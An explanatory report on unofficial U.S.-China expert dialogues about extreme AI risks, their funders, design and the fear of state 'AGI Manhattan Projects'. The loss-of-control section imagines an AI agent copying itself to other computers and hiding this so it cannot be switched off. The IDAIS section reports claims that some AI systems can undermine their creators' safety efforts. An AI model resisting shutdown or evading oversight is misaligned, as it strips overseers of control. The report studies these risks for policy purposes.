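# U.S.-China Track 2 Dialogues on Extreme AI Risks and the Idea of "AGI Manhattan Projects"

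## What are Track 2 dialogues and "AGI Manhattan Projects", and why are they discussed together?

Track 2 dialogues are unofficial meetings in which scholars, retired officials and other experts from rival countries discuss problems that their governments find hard to talk about. An "AGI Manhattan Project" is a large, state-directed crash programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before a rival does. Track 2 dialogues come from diplomacy and conflict resolution, while the idea of an AGI Manhattan Project comes from Silicon Valley and the national security debate in Washington. The two are discussed together because some funders and researchers fear that the United States or China, the two leading countries in AI, could rush into such a programme and neglect safety because it is unsure what the other is doing. They hope that early conversations between experts can make this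 less likely.

### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats classify talks as numbered tracks according to how official they are. Track 1 is ordinary diplomacy, in which governments negotiate and can make commitments. In Track 2, nobody speaks for a government. In Track 1.5, some serving officials take part, usually in a private capacity, alongside outside experts. Joseph Montville, who worked at the U.S. State Department, coined the terms "track one" and "track two" in 1981.

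In May 2024, U.S. and Chinese government envoys met in Geneva for their first official dialogue on AI. At about the same time, American and Chinese experts with close government ties met in Thailand for the latest round of an unofficial series of talks, as DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) reported.

Track 2 talks are unofficial, so people can say more in them. *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy*, from the United States Institute of Peace, explains that participants usually know their government's position but do not have to defend it. They can try out an idea, hear why the other side dislikes it and drop it without embarrassing anyone. But they cannot make agreements that bind a state. The 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization began as Track 2 talks, but officials had to take over before there was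 an agreement to sign.

The boundary between Track 1.5 and Track 2 is blurry in practice. Chinese participants need the Communist Party's permission to attend, and people on both sides commonly brief their own officials afterwards. Founders Pledge, a nonprofit through which entrepreneurs commit money to charity, funds several of these dialogues. Its *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* calls the term "track 1.5" not very useful. Founders Pledge sees no problem with ties between the dialogues and government, and it advises against funding talks that have no link to policymaking, because the aim is policy transfer, in which ideas or information from an unofficial dialogue are used in government decisions.

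### Frontier AI, AGI and extreme risks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. AGI is a level of ability, usually defined as matching or exceeding people at most intellectual work. Some definitions are stricter, such as the one in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), which requires AI to match or exceed human ability in *all* cognitive areas. A bipartisan group of U.S. senators acknowledged in 2024 that there was no wide agreement on what AGI is or how anyone would know it had arrived. Superintelligence usually means AI far beyond human ability, but since September 2026 the Trump administration has used "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI.

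Extreme risks are dangers that could kill very many people or be irreversible. AI could help someone make a biological weapon, for instance by guiding a person with little laboratory training through producing a dangerous pathogen. Someone could also use AI to attack infrastructure. Scott Singer, who works on U.S.-China AI relations at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, points out in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) that models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 have found security flaws that experts had missed for decades. An attacker could use the same skill against many banks at once, a danger U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has warned the financial sector about.

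Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. Suppose a company gives an AI agent a long task, and the agent works out that it cannot finish if anyone switches it off. It might then copy itself to other computers and hide what it had done. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, told the U.S. Senate in 2023 that a goal can imply self-preservation even if nobody meant it to. A Chinese standards committee has told AI providers to be careful with models that can deceive humans, replicate themselves or modify themselves.

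*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects both of these statements and many similar ones from the two countries. Because Wasil and Durgin looked specifically for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, their collection is poor evidence of how many people share the worry, though it is good evidence that prominent people in both countries describe these dangers in similar terms.

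### The Manhattan Project and the uses of its name

The original Manhattan Project was the American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. The U.S. Army took charge of it in 1942. It cost about $2 billion at the time and employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, most of whom did not know what they were helping to make. Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. Private companies such as DuPont did much of the work, including building and running the plants, but the government set the goal, paid for it and decided who could know what.

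The Manhattan Project aimed to build the atomic bomb before Nazi Germany did. But Germany decided in 1942 against a programme on that scale, according to *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on arms races started by mistake. The essay compares this to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when the United States hurried to build long-range missiles although the Soviet Union had decided in 1958 against a build-up of its own. It advises people who work on AGI to find out first whether the race exists.

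People who use the term "AGI Manhattan Project" do not all have the same features in mind. The term combines four features, and a project can have some of them without the others.

State funding means that public money pays for the chips, electricity and staff. State control means that officials decide what to build and who may use it. A government can fund companies that keep their own management, and it can also give orders to companies that spend their own capital. Secrecy may mean hiding a whole programme or only guarding its results against spies. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) bases its call for government involvement largely on the need for such protection, arguing that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI laboratory. Racing means that builders put speed first because they fear a rival will get there before them, and companies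 can do this without any help from a state.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted all four together in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*: the U.S. government takes charge, the leading laboratories merge more or less voluntarily, Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, and the state protects the work from foreign espionage. Other writers want a large national effort but reject the wartime model. An article in Lawfare, a national security publication, recommends the Apollo moon programme as a better template because it drew on more of society. The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* takes as its model the partnership between the U.S. government and drug companies that sped up the delivery of COVID-19 vaccines. The precedents differ on each of the four points.

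| Programme | State funding | State control | Secrecy | Racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Yes | Yes, with private contractors | Extreme | Against Germany |
| Apollo | Yes | Yes, with private contractors | Low; the goal was public | Against the Soviet Union |
| Operation Warp Speed | Yes, in large part | Partial; companies developed the vaccines | Low; the goal was public | Against a disease |
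| Aschenbrenner's forecast for AGI | Yes, in the trillions of dollars | Yes | High | Against China |

Sometimes the comparison is even looser. The Alexander Hamilton Society notes that the executive order behind the Genesis Mission, a U.S. Department of Energy initiative, compares the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The mission links national laboratories, supercomputers and datasets to speed up scientific research, which is very different from a secret effort to build AGI. A more neutral term, "public-private AGI programme", covers any large joint effort by government and companies to build AGI, whether or not it is secret, centralised or a race.

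### The security dilemma

Two governments can end up in a race that neither wanted. International relations scholars usually explain this with the security dilemma, a term the political scientist John Herz introduced in 1950. One state feels unsafe and strengthens its defences. Its rival sees the new weapons but cannot see the motive, so it assumes the worst and arms itself too. The first state takes this as proof that it was right to worry. After a few rounds, both are less safe than when they started, though neither had planned to attack.

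Founders Pledge gives an example from the Cold War. After President Nixon renounced biological weapons and the United States signed the treaty banning them, Soviet leaders apparently suspected a trick. Ken Alibek, a senior figure in the Soviet programme who later defected, wrote that he and his colleagues saw continuing defensive research at Fort Detrick, a U.S. Army site in Maryland, as a sign of hidden offensive work. The Soviet Union went on to run the largest biological weapons programme in history. This account relies heavily on defectors' testimony, and Founders Pledge says only that more contact between experts might "perhaps" have prevented this outcome.

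Some features of AI make such misreadings easier. Satellites can photograph a data centre just as they can a missile silo, but the images don't show what the software inside can do. Safety work can also be misread, because some training methods that make a model better behaved also make it more useful. A rival might therefore see a government's safety programme as an attempt to get ahead.

China's government says that it is concentrating on practical applications of AI, but many Americans who expect AGI to transform the world find this hard to believe. In *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at Carnegie, describes them as wondering whether the talk of applications is "a fake out for an AGI program hidden in the mountains somewhere." An American official who believed this would have a reason to propose a similar programme at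 home, which would give Chinese officials a reason to respond.

The theory applies only to states that want security and misread each other. If one of them does want to use AI to dominate the other, better information will confirm the other's fears. Founders Pledge accepts this, and considers it useful to learn that the other side cannot be trusted.

### The Carnegie project

One philanthropic project explicitly joined the two subjects. In December 2024, Founders Pledge began working with Carnegie on a plan to improve decisions about AI safety, and coordinated a $300,000 grant from its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund and other donors. Founders Pledge's *Reducing global risks* lists three tasks for Carnegie: working with AI laboratories and government officials to inform policy, hosting Track 2 dialogues on extreme risks from frontier AI, and integrating AI safety into future large public-private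 partnerships.

The third task is unusual because it prepares for programmes that might never exist. Founders Pledge reasoned that major partnerships between governments and AI companies may develop once armed forces grasp the strategic value of superintelligence. Christian Ruhl, who managed the fund, wrote of "the specter of an AI Manhattan Project". Founders Pledge cited as evidence a congressional commission's recommendation of such a project in November 2024, and the $500 billion Stargate plan for AI infrastructure. It dates Stargate to January 2024, but the plan was announced in January 2025, the month after the work with Carnegie began. Stargate may therefore have heightened the funder's concern, but it cannot have prompted the grant.

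The sum is tiny by government standards, but not in this field. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* puts all philanthropic funding for backchannel diplomacy involving the United States at $1 million to $4 million a year. The funder estimates that a single dialogue session usually costs $100,000 to $300,000, so Carnegie's whole grant could have paid for one to three sessions.

Neither Founders Pledge nor Carnegie appears to have published the project's results, a list of participants or a summary of any meeting that the grant paid for. Carnegie is not among the ten grantees in Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report*, but that list covers grants made in 2025, so the omission is weak evidence. Founders Pledge's database, *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community*, has separate entries for its support of Carnegie's work on preventing escalation in a nuclear war and on international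 crisis management, but those are different projects. Good Ventures' *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2025) lists $443,732 for Sheehan's research on AI governance, which is also a different project.

Carnegie does the kind of work the grant describes. According to his Carnegie biography, Singer convenes Track 2 dialogues between American and Chinese AI experts, and in May 2026 he urged the two governments to hold narrow talks on how to test models for extreme risks. Carnegie experts also joined members of Congress in January 2026 at a meeting of the Federation of American Scientists (2026) on AGI, misuse and loss of control. Nothing public connects any of this to the $300,000. The money may have paid for part of it, but private talks often leave no public record.

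The reasoning behind the project is easier to judge than its results. If leaders in Washington or Beijing believe that the other side is close to AGI, or is secretly trying to build it, they may start a crash programme of their own. The people who run it may then neglect safety because they fear that each month of testing will help the other side get ahead. Experts who talk early may reduce both dangers. They might correct a false belief about the other country before it leads a government to fund a programme. They might also work out methods of testing and control that a programme could adopt if it went ahead anyway, which is presumably why the grant covered the design of future partnerships as well as the talks.

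## Which unofficial U.S.-China AI dialogues exist, and how are they designed?

Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, has counted twelve unofficial AI dialogues between experts from China and the West, according to Jay Kimmel, a former U.S. diplomat who cited the figure in September 2026. The count covers the West as a whole, so the number of strictly U.S.-China dialogues is probably smaller. Three of the dialogues have enough of a public record to compare in detail, and their organisers differ widely in whom they invite and what they publish.

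### Brookings and Tsinghua

The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing have held talks on AI in national security since 2019. Each side sends a team of security and technology specialists. The American team includes Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman, who both worked in the Obama White House, and the Chinese team includes Xiao Qian of Tsinghua.

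The teams meet in third countries and say little about the meetings in public. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, published weeks before the first official talks in May 2024, explains that this discretion was partly meant to help the two governments gain confidence in dealing with each other directly. The meetings continued through the pandemic and a change of U.S. president. The ninth took place in Munich on 18 February 2024, the last day of the Munich Security Conference, which many people in the field already attend.

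By then the two sides had reached a shared understanding that AI-enabled weapons should comply with the laws of war, in particular the duties to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid disproportionate harm, and should operate under appropriate human oversight or control. They also agreed that people, rather than AI systems, must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. None of this binds either government, and "appropriate" oversight could mean that a person approves every strike, or only that somebody could in principle switch the system off.

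The teams also decided they needed a glossary. In Munich they took up the first six entries: lethality, weapons systems, autonomous weapons, unmanned systems, the pair "autonomy and automation", and human-machine interaction. For each entry, they compared the definitions that U.S. and Chinese government agencies had already published, rather than trying to write a common one.

The term "autonomous weapon" shows why this is useful. The U.S. Defense Department applies it to any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, China listed five basic features of lethal autonomous weapons, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. Few real weapons fit that description, so the two governments could both promise to ban autonomous weapons while agreeing on almost nothing.

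In 2024 Brookings suggested that officials also discuss cyberattacks on hospitals and dams, and AI-aided pathogens. By July 2026 the American participants emphasized these dangers, and the terrorists or criminals who might cause them, when describing the talks. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) is a podcast conversation from a UN conference where Edelman had just shared a stage with Xiao. In it, Edelman reported that Chinese contacts were among those worried about AI-aided bioterrorism. Hass thought that AI-aided hacking and threats to critical infrastructure were the most pressing subjects for the two governments. These are American accounts of a shared concern about non-state actors, and they are much less specific than the agreed points on weapons.

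### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together famous scientists, who publish what they agree on. Yoshua Bengio founded the series in 2023 with Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. The Safe AI Forum, which began as a project of the AI safety research group FAR.AI, organises the dialogues.

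IDAIS extends beyond the United States and China. Russell is the only one of its four founders who works in the United States, and people from Canada, Britain, Singapore and elsewhere have signed its statements. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* also lists signatories from AI companies, including Sam Bowman of Anthropic, Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance. Governance experts take part too, including Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment, who signed the Venice statement, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, who signed three of the five statements.

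Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) counts five IDAIS meetings up to spring 2026. Each ended with a joint statement.

| Meeting | Subject | What the signatories asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Uncontrolled development of frontier AI | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | AGI | Red lines that AI development must not cross |
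| Venice, September 2024 | AI safety as a "global public good" | Emergency preparedness, proof of safety from developers, research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI systems that deceive people or escape control | Mandatory safety evaluations, red lines that outsiders can verify, systems that are safe by design |
| London, April 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological misuse by non-state actors | Testing before release, limits on access, screening of orders for synthetic DNA |

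The Beijing red lines are the best known of these outputs. The scientists wanted to prohibit the development of AI systems that can replicate or improve themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their creators, and of systems that enable people to build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks. On the second day they presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI company 01.AI, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an announcement on FAR.AI's website. The organisers wrote that the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but did not name them.

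In Venice the group worked out how a government might enforce such red lines. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, by Nathan Gardels, includes the full recommendations. Gardels edits the magazine of the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the meeting. Developers would have to show their own government that a model will not cross a red line. A model whose abilities stay below an agreed early-warning threshold would need only limited testing. Above the threshold, the developer would have to submit a "safety case", a reasoned demonstration that the design makes harm unlikely, and the state could require independent experts to approve it before training or release continued. Monitoring would continue after release, and automatic checks would shut the model down if someone ran it in conditions it was not designed for.

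An international body would bring national safety authorities together. States might eventually check one another through audits, software records and mechanisms inside AI chips, but much of the technology does not exist yet. The signatories therefore asked for global research funds that would grow to equal a third of spending on AI research and development.

The later statements are evidence that AI systems have crossed the red lines, since they describe two kinds of systems that the Beijing proposal would have ruled out. In Shanghai, sixteen months after the Beijing meeting, the signatories said that some AI systems already had the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' safety efforts. By April 2026 they were describing frontier systems that could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser.

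The London statement is more urgent and more practical. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces it in Chinese and English. The signatories expected non-state actors with very little capacity to gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year. They wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of AI ability that would trigger testing and delay a release, and to put this into a legal compact because voluntary promises were not enough. Defenders of computer systems would get early access to fix flaws before attackers found them. Delay matters most for open-weight models because anyone can download and run them, and the developer cannot take them back.

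On biological risks, the signatories proposed that developers filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data of open-weight models, which might slow its spread while better safeguards are developed. They also proposed tiered oversight like that for laboratories that handle pathogens, with authorities getting early access to the riskiest models.

These consensus statements are weak evidence of what AI scientists in general believe, because the organisers choose whom to invite and people who doubt that AI poses extreme risks have little reason to come. They are better evidence that well-connected Chinese and Western scientists can agree on detailed measures and sign their names to them.

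### INHR and CACDA

INHR, a nonprofit that convenes American and Chinese experts, holds meetings with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA). The May 2024 meeting in Thailand appears to be one of them. DefenseScoop did not name the organisers in its report, but Founders Pledge quotes a participant from that report and describes them as a member of the dialogue on AI and biology that Founders Pledge funds.

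The American side is mostly former officials and military experts. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, joined around 2020, about two years after AI came up as a possible subject.

A former senior U.S. official told DefenseScoop that the Chinese side liked to begin with broad principles, and that the Americans used role-play to show why principles were not enough. In one exercise, an imaginary country's weapon kills another country's pilot, and the first country insists that this was unintended and that an algorithm went wrong. The players realised that real rivals would not believe this excuse unless the country had already done extensive work on safety standards and could show how its systems operated. The official described this as an eye-opener for the Chinese participants.

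The group then worked on definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons, aiming for rules that a military could use. Shanahan recalled that the two sides misunderstood each other until they wrote down their definitions, partly because the Chinese used a word that translates as "platform" where the Americans said "system". Next, the participants drafted standards for testing and evaluating military AI, which the Americans hoped to finalise in Thailand. One part covered investigations after an accident. Neither country would let the other inspect its weapons, so the group looked for a procedure that would give each side some reason to believe that the other's investigators would find the cause and that the weapon would stay out of service until engineers had fixed it.

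In one session, during a discussion of acceptable error rates, a Chinese official proposed a safety level of 75 percent. When the Americans objected, he asked, possibly as a joke, whether that would mean one dead American. He was probably a serving official, which would make at least that session Track 1.5 in the strict sense.

In 2024 the participants planned to turn to generative AI and chemical and biological weapons. Founders Pledge contributed €115,000 to a session on AI and biology, and in 2025 it gave INHR another $200,000 for work that also covers AI agents and AGI. Almost all public information about the earlier meetings comes from two American participants who believe in the process, and their Chinese counterparts might give a different account of principles and practice.

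### Other dialogues

Several other groups work on related subjects. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Track II* describes a dialogue on the digital economy that began in 2019. At Carnegie, Scott Singer convenes the previously mentioned dialogues between American and Chinese AI experts. The Institute for Security and Technology, a California think tank, received $140,000 from Founders Pledge in 2025 to plan new U.S.-China talks on AGI and superintelligence, designed to appeal to the Trump administration.

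Singapore held the second International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety in May 2026. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists researchers from Huawei and Fudan University. The aim was to direct public and private money to safety research so that the research keeps pace with what AI can do. The exchange does not fit neatly into the numbered tracks because a government organised it and scientists supplied the content.

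### Where the design advice comes from

Two publications give most of the advice on how to run these meetings. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) is a guide for organisers published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. The other, by Founders Pledge, is written for donors and draws on the academic literature and interviews with organisers, participants and policymakers.

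Guest and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is limited. They studied three earlier efforts: the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear arms control from 1957 onwards; the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists proposed safety rules for work on recombinant DNA; and a series of workshops on AI ethics that began in 2019. They also used handbooks on Track 2 diplomacy, but these mostly focus on violent conflicts, often between groups within one country. Otherwise, they relied on their own reasoning and experience, which included little work on AI safety dialogues.

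Heide now heads the Safe AI Forum. His guide is dated 31 October 2023, the same date IDAIS gives for its first meeting. IDAIS follows much of the guide's advice, but this is hardly independent support for that advice.

Neither publication compares similar dialogues run in different ways. The case for most design choices rests on a plausible reason and one or two historical examples.

### Who should attend

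Guest and colleagues recommend inviting mainly people with a technical background. Technical questions more often have a right answer that rivals can look for together, and they may keep working together when the conversation moves to policy. Their evidence includes a recollection by Paul Berg, the main organiser of Asilomar, that the scientists there were especially interested in technical ways of containing the danger, such as modified organisms that could not live outside a laboratory.

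Former officials know what a ministry can accept, and they can call their old colleagues after a meeting. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries: the people who know most about testing AI models often lack political authority, while those with authority lack the specialised knowledge. A meeting of only scientists or only former officials therefore lacks either the authority or the expertise. IDAIS tries to close the gap by including governance experts and presenting its statements to policymakers, while the INHR meetings try to do so through briefings to the Pentagon.

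The two kinds of participant may also disagree about what is possible. Kimmel asked thirteen people to rate twelve topics for a government dialogue. Seven were former U.S. officials who had taken part in official talks with China, and six were involved in unofficial (Track 2) work on AI safety. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress, while the Track 2 group was more hopeful about nearly all of them. The sample was small and came mostly from Kimmel's own contacts, so it cannot show how common these views are. The former officials' lower expectations may reflect better judgment or just fatigue. Still, organisers who invite only one group may hear only that group's assumptions.

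Founders Pledge cites a RAND Corporation study that stresses that the two sides should send participants of equal rank, and adds that senior people on one side tend to attract senior people on the other. This is practitioners' advice. Guest and colleagues caution that participants should also know how little control some of their counterparts have over their own institutions. Otherwise, when a company or university acts against what its participant promised, the others may take it for bad faith.

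Organisers must also consider domestic politics. Guest and colleagues propose inviting people with both hawkish and friendly views of the other country, so that neither government can dismiss the group as biased. Founders Pledge thinks that some Track 2 dialogues lean slightly to the left and wants more conservatives to take part, because the talks must survive changes of administration in Washington. This is one reason to connect Brookings with the more conservative Hoover Institution, as a 2025 grant did. The two institutions held roundtables and briefings for members of the Trump administration about the Brookings-Tsinghua talks.

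Whether to invite other countries depends largely on what the meeting should produce. A wider group brings in more expertise, may make the event feel less like a contest between two powers, and gives the result more legitimacy among countries that dislike having great powers decide for them. But more participants make agreement harder, and a wider group may feel tilted against China. Guest and colleagues found that, apart from the United States and China, India was the only one of the ten countries producing the most AI research that was not clearly a U.S. ally. Including more countries is worth these drawbacks for a statement to the whole world, as in IDAIS, but would add little to a comparison of American and Chinese military terms.

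### Publicity, place and time

Most of these meetings use some version of the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not who said it. Guest and colleagues recommend it because people speak more freely, and because a good idea may fail if everyone knows a controversial person proposed it. Pugwash's organisers thought confidentiality was essential, but Berg believed the presence of journalists at Asilomar protected the scientists from being accused of settling the matter in secret.

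The dialogues on AI have resolved this in different ways. Edelman values governments' ability to deny any connection with ideas from a Track 2 meeting, and the Brookings teams publish little. IDAIS keeps its discussions private but publishes its conclusions and the names of the signatories. Its influence depends on their fame, so anonymous statements would have almost none. Guest and colleagues thought public statements could also show each side that the other's experts are worried, giving it less reason to assume that the other won't reciprocate its safety measures. As a compromise in risky cases, they suggest naming only some participants and publicly acknowledging that others attended.

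Practitioners largely agree that a series of meetings is better than a single one. Founders Pledge recommends funding the same group for several years, because the first meetings are spent mostly on exchanging information and participants can solve problems only later. Hass, drawing on seven years' experience, says some meetings seemed to achieve nothing before the work suddenly moved forward. But a group that never changes misses out on the contacts and skills that new members bring. Guest and colleagues leave it to the organisers to decide how quickly the membership should change.

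The usual advice is to meet on neutral ground, such as Singapore or Switzerland, where neither side is the host and both can get visas. Visa problems kept some scientists away from Pugwash meetings. But IDAIS has held two of its five meetings in China and none in the United States. This seems to have helped, since the scientists met senior Chinese officials in Beijing and again in Shanghai. The Shanghai meeting also ended the day before the 2025 World AI Conference, which Concordia AI's *Special Edition* describes as a hub for policy dialogues and side events. For IDAIS, access to officials may have been worth more than neutrality, but security experts who need to meet discreetly would find it harder to give up neutral ground.

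Nearly all the organisers and participants whom Founders Pledge interviewed insisted that dialogues be held in person. Chinese participants often read out prepared statements in the formal sessions and speak more candidly over coffee or in the evening. Several interviewees recommended serving alcohol to encourage candid conversation, and Pugwash had a busy social programme for the same reason.

Some organisers cite research on contact between social groups to explain why informal time works. A 2006 meta-analysis found a correlation of about -0.2 between contact and prejudice, so people with more contact tended to be somewhat less prejudiced. But much of this research is about situations such as students of different races sharing a dormitory. Founders Pledge doubts that it transfers to rival states, whose disputes may have little to do with prejudice, and does not use it to justify its grants.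 The case for informal time therefore rests on the testimony of people who have attended many such meetings. Their agreement is some evidence, although people who found the informal time useless may have stopped attending.

A skilled chair can also help when the formal sessions get stuck. Guest and colleagues cite an example from Peter Jones, who wrote a handbook on Track 2 diplomacy. Jones noticed that two groups each saw their own side's politics as messy and the other side's as orderly, so each expected the other to move first. Once he pointed this out, the deadlock ended. Another remedy is to have a small working group discuss a single question separately. Jones suggests that Indian and Pakistani submariners might understand each other when their wider delegations do not.

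Much of the work happens before and after the meeting. The Americans who went to Thailand met officials from the Pentagon's policy and emerging technology offices beforehand, and planned to meet them again on their return. Participants use the first briefing to learn what would be useful to ask, and the second to report what they learned to people who can act on it. Founders Pledge also wants organisers to debrief their own side while memories are fresh and to assess which of the other side's claims are credible.

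### Costs and funders

A dialogue session usually costs $100,000 to $300,000, which covers hotel and conference rooms for a week and the briefings before and after. Founders Pledge bases this range on its own grants and has not published a breakdown.

Founders Pledge also argues that luxury can be worth paying for. Senior people may refuse to come without business-class flights and a good hotel, and comfortable surroundings may encourage frank conversation. Guest and colleagues recommend a comfortable venue too, so that participants are rested and feel appreciated. These claims are plausible, but the organisers and guests who make them benefit from the spending. Nobody seems to have checked whether expensive dialogues achieve more than cheaper ones.

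Founders Pledge has disclosed several grants for dialogues on AI and related work.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Brookings | $100,000 | U.S.-China dialogue on AI |
| INHR and CACDA | €115,000 | A session on AI and biology |
| INHR (2025) | $200,000 | Talks on AI and biosecurity, AI agents and AGI |
| Institute for Security and Technology (2025) | $140,000 | Planning for talks on AGI and superintelligence |
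| Hoover and Brookings (2025) | $50,000 | Roundtables and briefings for U.S. officials |

A dialogue's funding can damage it even if the funder never interferes. The Pugwash conferences lost credibility in the United States because Cyrus Eaton, a businessman whom many Americans considered sympathetic to communism, paid for much of their work. The Johnson administration kept its distance for fear that opponents would accuse it of dealing with communist stooges. Founders Pledge therefore recommends donors from neutral countries, or coalitions in which no single donor dominates, and the Pugwash precedent makes this one of the better supported pieces of advice. The Brookings-Tsinghua talks have received funding from the Los Angeles-based Berggruen Institute and the Australian Minderoo Foundation.

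The field is less diverse than this suggests. Founders Pledge describes itself in *Reducing global catastrophic risks* as one of the largest supporters of backchannel diplomacy on catastrophic risks, and it or its members have given money to Brookings, INHR and IDAIS. If it changed its priorities, all three could lose funding in the same year. Founders Pledge has also made much of the public argument that such dialogues work, so independent evaluations would be especially valuable.

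### Duplication and the National Academies forum

There are a dozen dialogues and few qualified people, so critics fairly complain that many of the meetings repeat one another. Founders Pledge itself makes this complaint in *The National Academies’ Conclave on Great Powers and Extreme Risks*. Leading Chinese AI experts are invited to several dialogues on similar topics, while other important subjects get no attention. Organisers often don't know what the others are doing.

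Public records show that the dialogues overlap in topics and people. The Brookings and INHR groups both worked for years on definitions of military AI terms. Between 2024 and 2026, the INHR group, the American participants in the Brookings talks and the London meeting of IDAIS all took an interest in AI-aided biological weapons. Fu Ying signed three IDAIS statements and had earlier issued a joint statement on AI with John Allen, a retired general who was then president of Brookings. Pan Xudong of Fudan University signed the Shanghai statement in 2025 and appears in the Singapore document a year later.

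In 2024, Founders Pledge granted $429,000 for a coordinating forum at the U.S. National Academy of Sciences. The two planned it after policymakers complained that they could not keep track of the unofficial dialogues. Under the plan, the forum, called the Conclave on Great Powers and Extreme Risks, meets in Washington twice a year. It brings together the organisers of American dialogues with China, Russia and India, the main funders, and officials from bodies such as the State Department, the Defense Department and the National Security Council. The organisers report on recent conversations as far as their confidentiality rules allow and discuss their next plans. The Academies' Committee on International Security and Arms Control hosts the forum because it has a reputation for independence and can work with administrations of either party.

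The forum should make it easier to notice when several groups are planning the same meeting, but it has no power to stop them. Organisers who depend on donations also have reasons not to drop a popular subject. The forum coordinates only the American side, although Chinese experts receive the surplus invitations.

Some repetition is useful, however. If one series collapses after a political crisis or loses its donor, another can continue. A government can also compare what Chinese participants in different dialogues say about the same question, which Founders Pledge considers one of the best protections against being misled. Agreement between groups would be more convincing if so many of them did not share the same experts and funder. Founders Pledge lists the right number of dialogues as an open question.

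## What can rivals discuss without leaking secrets or being misled?

Dialogue organisers want people who understand advanced AI to speak frankly with people from a rival country, but frank discussion can also leak secrets. Guest and Williams (2024) looked for subjects that American and Chinese experts can discuss without harming their own country's security in *Topics for track IIs*, a guide published by IAPS. They were concerned about two kinds of leak.

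### Two kinds of leak

The first is proliferation, the spread of knowledge about how to build AI that a rival could use for military or other harmful purposes. Safety experts can cause it unintentionally, because some safety techniques also make AI more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give more answers like those they rated highly. This makes the model easier to steer and so less likely to cause an accident, but it also makes the model better at whatever its owner wants, which might be writing code for cyberattacks. Guest and Williams add that research into how models work internally seems to have helped developers build models that can handle longer texts.

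The other is unintended capabilities disclosure, which means revealing what one's own side can do when its government would rather keep that secret. A participant might do this deliberately to build trust, or by accident. It is hard to explain what research a company is funding without hinting at what its models can already do.

A rival that learned a country's AI-aided cyber defences were excellent could prepare a different kind of attack. If it learned that the AI running a power grid was easy to fool, it would know where to strike. Uncertainty can also make a government cautious, so a rival that knew exactly what it faced might act more boldly.

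It is less clear whether these disclosures would speed up a race to build advanced AI. Guest and Williams cite two mathematical models with conflicting results. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that a race becomes more dangerous when competitors know more about each other's progress. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager later found that this happens only if a small lead greatly improves a competitor's chance of winning. Both models rely on strong assumptions, including that each developer behaves like a single rational actor. Guest and Williams therefore consider national security a much firmer reason than racing to worry about disclosure.

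Dialogues probably add little to the spread of technical knowledge. Guest and colleagues point out that researchers who want to share an insight can already publish it or present it at a conference, while those who think it should stay secret will presumably not reveal it at a dialogue either. American and Chinese researchers already work together more than researchers from any other two countries, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). In AI safety, China has been the largest foreign source of co-authors for American researchers since 2017. This is less reassuring about information that companies do not publish, such as the abilities of unreleased models, which someone senior enough to be worth inviting may know.

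### Which topics are safe

For most subjects, Guest and Williams ask whether people could have a useful conversation about it using only public information.

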